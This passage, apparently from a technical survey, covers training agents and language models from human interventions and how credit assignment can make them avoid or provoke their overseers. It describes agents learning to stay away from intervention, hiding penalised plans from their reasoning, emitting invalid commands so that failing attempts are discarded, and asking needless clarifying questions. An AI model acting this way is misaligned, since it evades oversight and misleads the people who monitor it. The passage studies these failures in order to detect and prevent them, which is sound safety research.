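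### Avoiding the overseer without doing the task

Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) found a more basic problem with penalties in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*. They trained agents to land a simulated spacecraft under an overseer who stopped any craft that descended too fast near the ground. The agents trained with RLIF learned to avoid being stopped by staying away from the ground, so they never landed.

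The explanation is geometric. Describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less:

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The descriptions of all possible policies, plotted together, form a solid with flat faces, edges and corners. If φ(s, a) is the chance that taking action a in state s triggers an intervention, a policy's intervention rate is the sum of d(s, a) × φ(s, a) over all states and actions. This sum is linear in d, so its minimum is at a corner or along an entire edge or face.

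If an overseer objects to every departure from the best action, the policies that avoid interventions correspond to a single point, and the agent can avoid interventions only by doing the task perfectly. These policies form a large face if the overseer objects to only one bad action in one state, and their task rewards can be very different. Pronovost and colleagues measure how informative an overseer is by the largest difference in task reward between policies that avoid interventions.

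The corridor has a small version of this. An agent that takes the detour and goes forward is never stopped, and its route is worth 7.2. An agent that takes the short route and then proposes "wait" is also never stopped, because the overseer has nothing to replace, but it earns 0. These two policies are the ends of an edge, and the penalties don't favour either one.

RLIF's underlying algorithm also rewards randomness, so among policies that avoid interventions it favours the more random ones. In the corridor it would follow each of the two about half the time. Pronovost and colleagues' remedy, called RIFT, uses a prior policy π₀ to choose between them, for example one trained on demonstrations. It maximises

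E[Σ γᵗ(−φ(sₜ, aₜ) − ω KL(π(sₜ) ‖ π₀(sₜ)))]

The KL term measures how far the new action probabilities are from the old ones. When ω is very small, RIFT puts avoiding interventions first and uses the prior policy only to choose among the options that remain. Suppose the prior policy takes the short route 70% of the time and proposes "wait" on 5% of its visits to X. It then produces "short, wait" on 3.5% of its trips and "detour, forward" on 30%. Ignoring discounting, RIFT keeps the ratio between these two and so takes the detour about 90% of the time.

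This works only if the prior policy already knows something about the task. Pronovost and colleagues prove that no rule for choosing among such policies suits every task. They also built a prior policy that had learned only to avoid interventions. It landed successfully nearly half the time, and RIFT barely changed that rate, as they predicted. RIFT doesn't protect the agent from neutral stops either, since the corridor agent still gives up the short route.

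### Late stops, false stops and the ending flag

Pronovost and colleagues then delayed the overseer's stops by a fixed number of steps. The figures are success rates on the landing task, tested without an overseer.

| Delay in steps | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 99% |
| 4 | 46% | 99% |
| 8 | 27% | 100% |
| 12 | 44% | 99% |
| 20 | 35% | 99% |
| 32 | 1% | 99% |
| 64 | 2% | 99% |

RLIF's results varied so much between runs that the differences among delays of 4 to 20 steps mean little, but the collapse at 32 steps is clear. RIFT's prior policy supplied the information that was lost when the stops came late. The overseer was a program with a constant delay, whereas people's delays vary.

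RIFT also worked despite stops unrelated to the agent's behaviour, which are like neutral stops penalised by mistake. It succeeded 92% of the time when such stops would interrupt 80% of good landings, and 61% of the time when they would interrupt 99%.

Pronovost and colleagues removed the penalty, so a stop had no reward of its own, but they marked each stop as a true ending. The policy still learned to avoid interventions, and its success rate collapsed, when it should have stayed close to the prior policy. RIFT therefore treats a stop as a truncation, with a target of −1 + γV(s′). A designer who omits the penalty but marks stops as true endings, which is the usual setting, can still end up with an agent that avoids its overseer.

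### A bonus for corrected steps

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) does the reverse of RLIF and adds a bonus, b, to every step that the human controls. The bonus is meant to make the robot explore the parts of the task that the human has pointed it towards, and the method doesn't assume that the corrections are good. A task reward of 1 for success still defines the goal.

With a single critic, this rewards the robot for getting into trouble. Suppose the human controls ten steps, each with a bonus of 0.5, and γ is 0.99. Together they are worth

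0.5 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99⁹) ≈ 4.8

Bootstrapping passes the intervention bonus back to the step before the takeover, so the action that got the robot stuck is worth about 4.7 even before any task reward. A robot that succeeds without help earns at most 1. The critic also credits the bonus to states and actions without recording that a human was involved, so the robot would keep seeking out those states after the human had left.

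Teegavarapu and colleagues use two critics to prevent this. Let h be 1 if the human controlled the step and 0 if not, and let a′ be a fresh draw from the robot's own policy. The targets are

- for the task critic, r + γQ_task(s′, a′);
- for the optimistic critic, r + bh + γQ_task(s′, a′).

The update runs in this order:

1. The task critic moves towards its target, which contains no bonus.
2. The optimistic critic moves towards a target that contains the bonus for this step only, because the value of the next state comes from the task critic.
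3. The policy shifts towards actions that the optimistic critic rates highly, and also copies the human's corrections to a small extent.

No target bootstraps from the optimistic critic, so the bonus can't propagate back even one step. As in Safe Sarsa, sampling a′ keeps the human's next action out of both targets.

In the corridor, suppose a human always takes over in D and goes forward, which now earns 8 + b. A single critic values "detour" at 0.9 × (8 + b), which exceeds 9 once b is above 2. The agent then takes the worse route to reach D, where the human will take over. With two critics, only "forward" in D gets the bonus, and "detour" stays at 7.2.

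Teegavarapu and colleagues tested bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5 on simulated robot tasks with a simulated human. The success rate was stable over the whole range with two critics, but with one critic it fell as the bonus grew. They also trained a simple Q-learning agent to cross a 20-by-20 grid, with a noisy expert who sometimes took over. The single critic spread the bonus to all the cells the agent had visited, and the agent got stuck. With two critics, the values rose steadily towards the goal and the agent reached it.

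Most of the experiments used a b of only 0.025. At that value, ten corrected steps would be worth 0.24 even with one critic, and a single takeover would have to last about 51 steps for its bonus to match the task reward. This small value gives some protection by itself, though the bonuses from many short takeovers could add up to the same amount.

### What the two critics leave open

Teegavarapu and colleagues argue that the bonus fades by itself. As the robot improves, people take over less often, corrected steps make up a smaller share of the stored data, and the two critics converge. The fading can be slow. If the human controls 1,000 of the first 5,000 steps and none after that, corrected steps still make up 10% of the data at step 10,000. If the robot never repeats the action the human took in a particular state, every record of that action there still carries the full bonus.

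The proof that the bonus does not spread backward is also limited to values stored in separate table entries, whereas these robots use neural networks. Teegavarapu and colleagues acknowledge that a network extends the bonus to similar situations, and they count this as useful exploration. But camera images from just before and just after a takeover can look almost the same, so some of the bonus may still reach the behaviour that led to the takeover.

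The bonus also goes to every corrected step, good or bad. If someone moves a robot aside to let a colleague pass, Q-OIL rewards the robot for moving aside. This leak occurs at the step where the human acted, and separating the critics doesn't affect it.

### When people actually step in

Before designing Q-OIL, Teegavarapu and colleagues studied how people intervene. Eight people who were familiar with remote control each supervised a simulated robot on three tasks while it trained. The 24 runs produced about 200,000 steps, and the humans controlled about 40,000 of them. The researchers judged both robot and human against a separately trained policy and its value function.

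People tended to take over after the value of the robot's situation had stopped rising or had begun to fall. The protocol may explain part of this pattern, because participants were supposed to intervene when the robot was failing or "making insufficient progress". RLIF assumes that people react to a bad action, but by that standard the robot's actions just before a takeover were hardly worse than its actions at other times.

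Teegavarapu and colleagues used the finding to build a simulated overseer that becomes more likely to take over if the value has dropped by more than 0.158 in the last nine steps. They tested its predictions on human data they hadn't used to fit it.

| Model of the overseer | Predicted takeovers that were real | Real takeovers predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 8% | 8% |
| Reacts to a bad action | 11% | 45% |
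| Reacts to stalled progress | 18% | 61% |

Stalled progress is the best of the three predictors, but more than 80% of its predictions were false alarms. The model still leaves out most of what determines when a person steps in.

The corrections were often poor. After a human's correction, the goal was on average 3.2 times as many steps away as after the best action, compared with 1.9 times for ordinary demonstrations. About 30% of takeovers moved the robot further from the goal. The human's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the participant. A bonus on every corrected step therefore rewards many bad moves, which is one reason to keep the bonus small.

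### Bonuses with real users and robots

In a second study, four people supervised six training methods on two simulated tasks, for 48 runs in total. Q-OIL had the highest success rates and needed fewer interventions than the other methods. RLIF and HIL-SERL, the latter of which adds the corrections to its data with no bonus or penalty, both failed to learn within the budget of 8,000 steps on one task and 12,000 on the other.

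The closest comparison is with BC+RL, which is Q-OIL with the bonus set to zero. Teegavarapu and colleagues used both methods to improve a pretrained policy on a two-armed robot.

| Task | Measure | BC+RL | Q-OIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a bottle in a backpack's side pocket | Success | 0% of 30 | 50% of 30 |
| | Steps under human control in training | 25% | 18% |
| Pouring coffee beans from a test tube | Success | 30% of 10 | 70% of 10 |
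| | Steps under human control in training | 24% | 11% |

The difference on the coffee task could easily be chance. Chance variation between trials is unlikely to explain the difference on the backpack task, but that result appears to come from one training run per method, and results can also vary between runs of the same method.

The lower share of human control is mild evidence that the bonus did not reinforce the robot's behaviour leading up to takeovers. A robot that had learned to provoke help would probably have increased that share. A better test would compare how often the robot enters the situations that used to prompt takeovers, with and without the bonus.

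### Choosing between a penalty and a bonus

RLIF treats the timing of an intervention as reliable, but not the correction. Q-OIL treats neither as fully reliable, but still uses the correction as a hint. Each group's simulated overseer behaves much as its own method requires, so the simulations can't show which assumptions fit real overseers. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that changing the simulated overseer changed which rival methods performed best. HG-DAgger, for example, did well with an overseer who reacted to bad actions. The six methods ranked in the same order with their own simulated overseer as with four real users, which is encouraging, but four users is a small sample.

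The bonus did better in the 48 runs with real users, though its designers ran those tests. RLIF succeeded on a real robot, so the method can work when the human's timing is good enough. A designer could use both, since the penalty applies to the steps before the takeover and the bonus to the steps during it. Res-HIL already combines a penalty with imitation of the corrections.

If credit for a bonus spreads to the actions that preceded the intervention, the agent learns to provoke its overseer. Using separate critics largely prevents this while preserving the bonus's purpose. A penalty teaches the agent to avoid interventions, which it can do either by behaving well or by staying out of the overseer's sight. The intended lesson is therefore harder to separate from the unintended one than it is with a bonus. Anchoring the agent to a prior policy helps only if that policy wouldn't hide from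 the overseer.

Another option is to penalise a different learner for the use of help. The scheduler in *UniIntervene++* receives a fixed penalty each time it calls one of the automatic helpers, plus a penalty that grows with how long the chosen controller runs. The robot's own policy does not receive these penalties, so they give it no reason to avoid help. Human takeovers remain a separate safety measure, and neither the scheduler nor the policy is penalised for them.

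### What late reactions do to each

When the human reacts late, the penalty falls on the wrong steps. Suppose a robot makes a mistake, the human takes over three steps later, and the step just before the takeover gets −1. If the robot could not have prevented the takeover after making the mistake, bootstrapping passes the penalty back, and with γ at 0.99 the mistake eventually gets a value of about −0.98. If the robot had already begun to recover when the human stepped in, the penalty falls on the corrective action instead, and the robot learns to avoid it.

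Confining the penalty with a second critic, as Q-OIL does with the bonus, would stop it from spreading to earlier choices, but in this example the mistake would then not be penalised. A confined penalty has to be applied to exactly the right step, and the GAINS operators couldn't consistently mark the same moment. If people respond to stalled progress, there may be no single right step, since a robot can stall through a long series of slightly unhelpful actions.

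A bonus avoids this problem if the log marks the handovers correctly, because it then records exactly which steps the human controlled. But the later the human steps in, the deeper the robot already is in trouble, so the bonus rewards ways of escaping from bad situations that a better policy would never enter. Pronovost and colleagues similarly criticise HG-DAgger because it can teach a robot to correct its mistakes instead of avoiding them. With Q-OIL, the robot has to learn to avoid mistakes from the task reward, which is only 1 and comes at the end. In a long task, it may take many episodes for the effect of that reward to reach the original mistake.

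## Training language-model agents on stops and corrections

A language model writes text in small units called tokens, each a word or part of one. When it works as an agent, it repeatedly writes reasoning and then an action, such as a search or a command, and the environment returns a result. People can intervene much as they do with robots. A user can press a stop button, refuse permission for a command, take over and rewrite code the agent wrote, or redirect the agent with a message such as "no, use the other file".

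The trainer can assign credit to each token, to each turn or to the whole episode. In one software-engineering set-up that Zhang cites, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. A single score for the episode covers all 131,000 tokens, while a score for each turn covers about 2,000. Token-level credit usually needs a critic, and the credit may extend back only a short way. At the settings used earlier to illustrate generalized advantage estimation, a surprise affects about 17 earlier steps, which is roughly a dozen words if each step is a token.

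### The same advantage for every token

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is a popular way to train language models without a critic. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and each attempt gets a reward R. Its advantage is

A = (R − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Every token in the attempt gets this same A, including the tokens of the model's reasoning.

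Suppose a coding agent attempts a task eight times. Five attempts succeed and receive a reward of 1, and a user stops the other three, which receive 0. The mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.484. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives every token in a successful attempt an advantage of +0.77 and every token in a stopped attempt an advantage of −1.29, including those in its sound early steps.

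These numbers depend on how many attempts the user stops:

| Stopped attempts out of eight | Advantage if stopped | Advantage if successful |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.65 | +0.38 |
| 3 | −1.29 | +0.77 |
| 5 | −0.77 | +1.29 |
| 7 | −0.38 | +2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | None succeed |

If the user stops one of eight attempts for maintenance and the other seven succeed, the stopped attempt's advantage is about twice as negative as it would be if the user had stopped three. If the user stops all eight, every advantage is 0, so the agent learns nothing, even if the user meant to teach it something. Groups with no successes are common on hard tasks. In *InT*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) found that more than 80% of groups had no success at the start of training on a set of Olympiad-level maths problems.

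Blaming sound steps doesn't always change what the agent prefers. If all eight attempts begin by reading the same file, that step gets an advantage of −1.29 in the three stopped attempts and +0.77 in the other five, which adds up to zero. Sound steps become less likely when they are more common in the stopped attempts. Suppose four of the eight attempts run the project's tests on a shared server, and the user stops three of these because a colleague needs the server. The attempts that ran the tests have an average advantage of −0.77, and the others have +0.77. The agent becomes less likely to run tests, although the stops were neutral and running tests is good practice.

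Even the cancellation can fail if stops make attempts shorter. The standard GRPO formula divides each attempt's update by its length in tokens. If the stopped attempts last 5,000 tokens and the successful ones 20,000, each token in a stopped attempt has four times the weight of a token in a successful one. Reading the file then gets four times as much blame as credit. Some programs average over all the tokens in the group instead, which avoids this problem.

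A trainer who knows which stops were neutral can remove those attempts before computing the mean. Suppose two of the three stops were neutral and one was instructive. The remaining group has five successes and one failure, so the instructive stop gets −2.24 and each success gets +0.45. As with deleting interrupted episodes in the corridor, this is safe only if the neutral stops were unrelated to how the attempts were going.

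### Comparing actions from the same point

Zhang's survey covers 69 papers published between January 2024 and July 2026, 56 of which introduce a method for assigning credit within an episode. Some of these methods estimate the value of a partial answer by sampling many continuations from it. Others train a separate model to score each step, and others work backward from the result to find which actions made it more likely.

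According to Zhang, a score from a critic or judge is only a prediction until someone checks it against what happens when the agent acts differently. The cleanest check is to restore the situation just before an action, try both that action and an alternative, and compare the final rewards. The average difference over many pairs is an unbiased estimate of the action's contribution, provided that the same rules govern everything that follows in both branches.

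Those rules include the overseer. In the corridor, comparing "short" with "detour" gives 9 − 7.2 = +1.8 if nobody intervenes during the comparison, and 4.5 − 7.2 = −2.7 if the overseer still stops half the trips through X. Each estimate is correct for the conditions it was made under. For neutral stops, a trainer should run the comparison without the overseer.

Restoring the situation can be difficult. Zhang distinguishes feeding the old text back to the model from restoring the environment it was working in. If a user stopped a coding agent just after it deleted a folder, replaying the conversation does not bring the folder back, so the comparison starts with the environment in the wrong state.

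*TreeHCA* (Mukherjee, Carleton and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this idea to train agents that answer questions with a search tool. It measures the probability the model assigns to the reference answer before and after each turn. A drop suggests that the turn made success less likely, so the program returns to the point before that turn and samples several alternatives. It picks one, favouring those that raised the probability, and lets the agent continue to a final answer.

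This selection makes good continuations more common than they would be if the agent acted alone. To compensate, the program weights each continuation in inverse proportion to its score. Suppose a turn has two continuations. The first scored 0.5 and failed, with an advantage of −1.29, and the second scored 2 and succeeded, with an advantage of +0.77. A simple average would give the turn an advantage of −0.26, but with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 it gets −0.88.

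Human corrections create the same bias. Using these weights requires knowing the selection rule, so cutting the credit at the control boundary is again the simpler remedy. Mukherjee and colleagues' method outperformed every baseline overall on seven question-answering benchmarks, but the tests included no human interventions.

### Sharing out the blame in failed episodes

In *ProAS*, Ding, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied how uniform credit affects agents in ALFWorld, a text-based world of household tasks such as heating an object and putting it away. They built a graph of known routes to success for each task. An action is "reasonable" if it is a valid step on one of these routes, and "advancing" if it also takes the agent somewhere new on the route.

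In successful attempts, 41.6% of the actions were unreasonable, yet GRPO reinforced them along with the rest. Unreasonable actions can do lasting harm because they stay in the history that the model reads. When Ding and colleagues added four unreasonable steps to the history of one attempt without changing the state of the world, the success rate of its continuations fell from 82% to 58%. The same could happen when a user repairs an agent's work but leaves its mistakes in the conversation.

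They then took one failed attempt, forbade the original action at four different points and sampled 50 continuations from each.

| Non-advancing steps from that point on | Success after forbidding the action |
|---|---|
| 47 | 24% |
| 23 | 16% |
| 11 | 10% |
| 4 | 0% |

Changing an early action helped most in this attempt. One attempt is little evidence for a general rule, but Ding and colleagues based their penalty on this pattern. If an attempt does better than average, unreasonable actions get an advantage of 0. If it does worse, each step's share of the penalty is proportional to the number of non-advancing steps from that step to the end.

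A 1.5-billion-parameter model's success rate in ALFWorld rose from 70.3% under plain GRPO to 87.0%. Most of the gain depended on the rule for successful attempts. Removing that rule lowered the rate by 15.4 points, while returning to uniform blame for failures lowered it by only 3.7.

The penalty rule doesn't protect sound early steps. Suppose a user stops an attempt after ten steps, of which the first four advanced the task and the last six didn't. GRPO gives every step −1.29. Under the new rule, the first five steps get −1.72 and the last gets −0.29, so the four sound steps are penalized more than under GRPO. The rule counts everything that went wrong after a step, whether or not that step caused it.

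Under this rule, if every step before a neutral stop advanced the task, the count is zero throughout and the agent correctly gets no penalty. But if the third of ten steps was wasted, the rule leaves the total penalty unchanged and puts all of it on the first three steps, at −4.3 each.

Ding and colleagues also tried exempting all reasonable actions in failed attempts from blame, and success fell by 14.1 points. Their definition of reasonable includes valid but pointless actions, such as walking back and forth, so the drop doesn't show that blaming sound steps is useful.

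In another test, Ding and colleagues deleted 40% of the graph, and the agent still beat plain GRPO by 7 points. When they instead replaced the labels with random ones, success fell to 47.7%, far below plain GRPO. If the same holds for intervention labels, leaving the reason for a stop blank would do less harm than guessing it.

### Crediting a draft that someone will correct

If an agent writes a first draft and someone then improves it, the trainer can credit the draft with its own quality or with the quality of the corrected version. Tian, Tang and Wu (2026), in *Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit*, compared these two options using a model that reproduces pictures by writing programs in the drawing language TikZ. The model writes a program, runs it, sees the result, and writes a second version.

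Let S₀ be the score of the first picture and S₁ the score of the second. A program that doesn't run scores 0. Tian and colleagues credit the first program with S₁, the final quality, and the correction with S₁ − S₀, the improvement. They then varied both choices:

| Credit for the first program | Credit for the correction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Final quality, S₁ | Improvement, S₁ − S₀ | The model learned to make useful corrections |
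| Its own quality, S₀ | Improvement, S₁ − S₀ | First programs slightly more likely to run at step 50; corrections made little difference |
| Final quality, S₁ | Final quality, S₁ | Training failed from step 26 |
| Its own quality, S₀ | Final quality, S₁ | Training failed from step 26 |

The choice of credit for the correction mattered most. If the correction is credited with the final quality, S₁, one that spoils a good picture can receive more credit than one that greatly improves a bad picture. On 8,000 recorded attempts, crediting final quality instead of improvement changed the sign of the correction's advantage 37.2% of the time. In both runs that used final quality, the corrections kept getting longer until most of them failed to run. Once every score in a group was 0, the advantages were also 0, so the model had no signal to help it recover.

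The model's first drafts also improved under the preferred credit rule, even though that rule credits drafts with the final quality. On 945 new pictures, 92.70% of its first programs ran, compared with 88.25% for a model given the same amount of extra training without corrections.

The result might be different if a person made the corrections. Suppose an agent writes one draft worth 0.3 and another worth 0.6. A user spends an hour improving the first to 0.9 and accepts the second as it is. If the trainer credits each draft with its final quality, the worse draft gets 0.9 and the better one gets 0.6, so the agent learns to write drafts that people feel they have to fix. Crediting only the improvement would be worse still, because the worse draft would get 0.6 and the better one 0. Tian and colleagues reject this method for the first program because it rewards a worse start for the same final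 score.

A draft that is easy to improve is valuable when the same model will revise it. If a human will correct the draft instead, it should get credit only for its own quality, which is the rule in the second row. In the experiment, the model trained with this rule learned little about correcting, but that doesn't matter if correcting is the human's job.

### Learning from a single corrected step

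Yang and colleagues train on the correction directly instead of turning it into a reward. They show a small language model one of its own failed solutions to a maths problem together with a correct reference solution. The model finds the first wrong step in its solution and writes a replacement for only that step. This is easier than solving the problem because the model only has to compare two texts.

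They tested the replacements on 334 problems that the model had failed in all of 128 attempts.

| Where the model continues from | Attempts that succeed | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| After the wrong step | 0.0713% | 29 |
| Just before the wrong step | 0.0726% | 31 |
| After a replacement written without the reference | 0.171% | 47 |
| After a replacement written with the reference | 1.56% | 80 |

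The setup in the second row resembles blocking the agent and letting it try again. It made almost no difference, since the model tended to go wrong again. On problems this hard, knowing that a step is wrong doesn't help a model much if it can't find a better one.

Yang and colleagues train the model to imitate the steps before the mistake and then the correction, but nothing after it. A model trained this way solved 202 of 235 sample problems. A model trained without the earlier steps solved 162, probably because it began its solutions differently and the correction no longer fitted. A model trained on the rest of the successful solution as well solved only 111. After further training with GRPO, accuracy on a set of Olympiad-level problems was nearly 14% higher than the original model's.

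This method avoids blaming every step equally because it penalises none of them. It makes the sound steps before the mistake more likely, and the mistake becomes less likely only because the replacement takes its place. The difference from equal blame is large for long solutions, because more than 60% of first mistakes came after the fiftieth step.

The same method could work when a user corrects a coding agent, if the trainer can tell which step was the first mistake. If the user notices a problem five turns late, the mistake is among the earlier steps treated as sound, and the agent learns to repeat it. A neutral stop involves no mistake, but a model asked to find one might name a sound step anyway, so the trainer should leave neutral stops out.

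### Users' rejections and follow-ups

In all of these language-model experiments, the corrections came from a model and the scores from tests, reference answers or image comparisons. Companies with many users can also train on what people do with a model's work. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, described a simple case in 2025. Its autocomplete model earned 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepted, lost 0.25 for one the user rejected, and got 0 for showing nothing. If the user accepts with probability p, a suggestion is worth

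0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model should stay silent unless p is above 25%. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, as intended here, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Credit assignment is easy because each suggestion gets its own reward, and a rejection doesn't affect the rewards for earlier suggestions.

In 2026, Cursor reported two unwanted behaviors in a coding agent that it was training on users' responses. The company had been discarding attempts that contained an invalid command. The agent began to produce invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded attempt can't incur a penalty. Cursor dealt with this by counting invalid commands as failures. The agent also began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since part of its reward depended on the edits it made. Cursor changed the reward to address this.

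If the trainer deletes every attempt that a user stops, an agent that is doing badly benefits from getting stopped. Suppose a success earns a reward of 1, a failure earns −1, and the agent has a 30% chance of success on a hard task. Finishing the task earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, while a deleted attempt counts as 0.

Follow-up messages have the same problems as late or unexplained stops. A complaint at turn 12 may concern a decision at turn 3, or the user may have changed their mind. If complaints are the only penalty, the agent isn't penalised for mistakes the user doesn't notice, so training favours hidden mistakes over visible ones.

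### When a penalty on the output changes the reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read it for signs of unwanted plans. Some developers avoid penalising the reasoning directly because the model might learn to leave such plans out. Experiments with reasoning models have found that penalising only the output can also make the model mention the penalised behaviour less often in its reasoning, even when the behaviour continues.

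This can happen in two ways. First, the same network writes both the reasoning and the output, so training that makes certain words less likely in one can make them less likely in the other. Second, GRPO's credit assignment gives the reasoning tokens the same advantage as the output tokens.

Suppose all eight attempts at a task take a forbidden shortcut, and the reasoning in four of them discusses it openly. Three of these four also mention the shortcut in their report to the user, who stops them. The other five attempts go unnoticed and earn 1. As in the example of running tests on the shared server, the average advantage is −0.77 for attempts that discuss the shortcut in their reasoning and +0.77 for those that don't. Training therefore teaches the agent to stop writing about the shortcut, but does nothing to discourage taking it, because every attempt took it.

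One remedy is to apply the penalty only to the output tokens, while the task reward still goes to all tokens. In the example, the reasoning tokens would then not be penalised for the report that followed. The penalty can still change the reasoning, though, because the same network produces both. Another remedy is to use separate models for the reasoning and the output, so that a penalty on the output doesn't change the reasoning model. In experiments, separating the two in these ways has kept more of the behaviour visible in the reasoning. MONA's one-step episodes don't help within a turn, since the reasoning and the action still receive the same score.

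When the penalty applies only to the agent's commands and not to its reasoning, the agent learns less from an instructive intervention. If the agent planned something harmful in its reasoning and the user stopped the resulting command, the penalty changes the command but not the plan that led to it. The developer accepts this so that the reasoning still shows what the agent is planning.

### Why a trait spreads during training

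Whether one stop changes an agent's habits depends on what the stopped attempts have in common. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes a more general principle, that training selects for a pattern of thinking to the extent that the pattern leads to behaviour that gets it selected. How common the pattern becomes also depends on how likely it was to begin with.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, aims to make such arguments measurable with Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for working out which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward for its own sake. *Physics of RL* reached a similar conclusion from a toy model,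 in which reward-seeking could start out very rare and still dominate if the training was varied enough.

The prediction suggests a risk for agents that people often stop. Suppose an agent trains on 50 kinds of task, and stops reduce its reward in all of them. A trick for avoiding the overseer in one kind of task would raise its reward only there, while a general habit, such as leaving anything a user might object to out of its reports, could raise it in all 50. Varied training would favour the general habit, which the agent is also more likely to carry over to new tasks.

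That is an inference from the framework, which concerns training pressures in general and doesn't show that human stops make agents avoid oversight. The general habit would also have to occur sometimes before training could reinforce it. The evidence on reward-seeking is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI found an effect in versions of o3, but vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, could not reproduce it on the open model Olmo 3.

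The pressure to avoid the overseer also depends on how the trainer assigns credit. Avoiding the overseer benefits the agent on all 50 kinds of task if each stop counts as a failure, but on none of them if neutral stops don't affect the advantages.

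## Testing whether interventions have changed what the agent prefers

The rate of human intervention can fall because the agent's policy has improved or because the agent has learned to stay away from its overseer. Developers who train with human help often track this rate and treat a fall as progress. *ARMADA* (2025) describes a system in which people share control of several robots, and expects reliance on people to "decline as the policy improves". After two rounds of further training, the system's intervention rate had fallen by 23.3 percentage points, compared with 8.8 for a rival system called Sirius.

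### Why a falling intervention rate is weak evidence

In the corridor, the overseer stops half of all trips on the short route. If training works as intended and the stops don't affect what the agent prefers, it keeps taking the short route and the intervention rate stays at 50%. If the stops do affect its preferences, the agent switches to the detour and the rate falls to zero. The lower rate is therefore a sign that the agent has learned to avoid being stopped, even though it looks like an improvement on a graph.

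The intervention rate is no more reliable for instructive stops. The spacecraft that Pronovost and colleagues trained with RLIF never landed, and so avoided being stopped. The rate can also fall because the overseer gets tired or begins to trust the agent, even if the agent hasn't changed.

*How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* shows that a robot can stop prompting interventions and still fail at its task. An operator with a foot pedal supervised a robot hand that was learning to pick up objects. On three tasks, the operator eventually stopped intervening under both the paper's new method and a comparison method. But with the pedal disabled, robots trained with the comparison method succeeded in only 83%, 77% and 60% of trials.

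Part of the gap comes from the operator's rule, which allowed a takeover only if the robot was about to leave its workspace or had dropped or was losing the object. A robot that ran out of time therefore failed the test without prompting a takeover. The tested versions may also come from slightly earlier in training than the end of the intervention graph. The new method's robots succeeded in 100%, 97% and 90% of trials. These success rates are much better evidence of learning than the intervention rate, though they come from one training run per method on each task.

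### A test procedure

Before training, the developer should write down what the intervention is meant to teach. After a neutral stop in the corridor, the agent should still rank "short" above "detour". After an instructive stop, it should rank "detour" higher, and its other preferences should stay the same. Without this record, a switch to the detour could count as either a success or a leak.

The next step is to train agents with and without interventions on the same task, with the same settings, random seeds and number of training steps. The overseer should follow a fixed rule, because a person who knows which method is running may treat that method differently. If a program replaces the human, it should intervene for the reasons people do, such as the stalled progress that Teegavarapu and colleagues observed.

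Interventions also reduce how much of the task the agent sees, so a third group is useful as a control. In this group, the overseer stops half the trips on each route. If the agent counts those stops, "short" is worth 4.5 and "detour" 3.6, so it still takes the short route. If only the agents stopped in X switch to the detour, the cause is where the stops happened, not the lost experience.

The developer then turns learning off, removes the overseer and compares the groups. The comparison should include value estimates or action probabilities as well as choices. If the overseer stops fewer than one trip in five, the leak lowers the value of "short" without changing the agent's choice.

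An agent may have learned to avoid or provoke interventions without getting a chance to show it, so the test should let it do either for a small loss of reward. For avoidance, suppose pressing a button at S reduces the agent's reward by 0.5 and switches the overseer off for one trip, without using up a step. If the agent ignores stops, it values the short route at 9 without the button and 8.5 with it, so it doesn't press. If it counts them, it values the short route at 4.5 without the button and 8.5 with it, and the detour at 7.2, so it presses. The penalty for pressing must be below 1.8, because with a larger one this agent would take the detour instead. The button in the off-switch grid of Leike and colleagues serves the same purpose.

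To test whether the agent provokes interventions, suppose it can "stumble", which carries a penalty of 0.5 and brings a human who walks it to the goal. Stumbling is worth 8.5, so an agent that can get 9 alone has no reason to do it. If the human's final step carries a bonus of 1 and a single critic propagates that bonus back to the stumble, stumbling is worth 0.9 × 11 − 0.5 = 9.4, and the agent learns to stumble. The developer should test the two options in separate runs, since an agent might also call the human just to get past the stops. Both options must be available during training, or an agent that stores its values in a table will have no estimates for them.

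If a leak appears, the last step is to change one credit-assignment setting at a time and repeat the comparison. This is more informative if the developer can predict the results well. For example, if λ is the cause in the corridor, "short" should be worth 9 − 4.5λ, so the agent should take the short route at λ = 0.3 and the detour at λ = 0.5. The developer should make the same change in the uninterrupted group, because changing λ or γ can alter behaviour even without interventions.

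Changing one setting can fail to reveal a cause if two settings leak at once. With generalized advantage estimation, for example, correcting only the critic or only the advantage sum leaves the corridor agent on the detour. It therefore also helps to start from a configuration with no leak and add the suspected settings back one by one.

### A cart-pole experiment that did not decide

In *(Non-)Interruptibility of Sarsa(λ) and Q-Learning*, Richard Möhn compared interrupted and uninterrupted agents on cart-pole, a standard exercise in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on it. In the interrupted version, Möhn's program stopped the agent whenever the cart moved more than 1.0 units right of centre. An agent that had learned to avoid these stops should spend more time on the left.

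Möhn first reported a clear effect. Interrupted Sarsa(λ) agents spent four to six times as many steps on the left as uninterrupted ones, and interrupted Q-learning agents two to three times as many. But Stuart Armstrong found a flaw in the counting, which Möhn explained in a LessWrong comment under the name rmoehn. An uninterrupted cart could go past 1.0 and come back, and its steps after returning still counted, while an interrupted cart could not return. Even an agent unaffected by the interruptions could therefore appear to avoid the right side.

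Once Möhn stopped counting at the first crossing in both groups, the effect was no longer consistent. With Sarsa(λ), the interrupted carts leaned further left than the uninterrupted ones in three of five sets of runs, and further right in the other two. Möhn marked the report as outdated and warned that its conclusions did not appear to hold.

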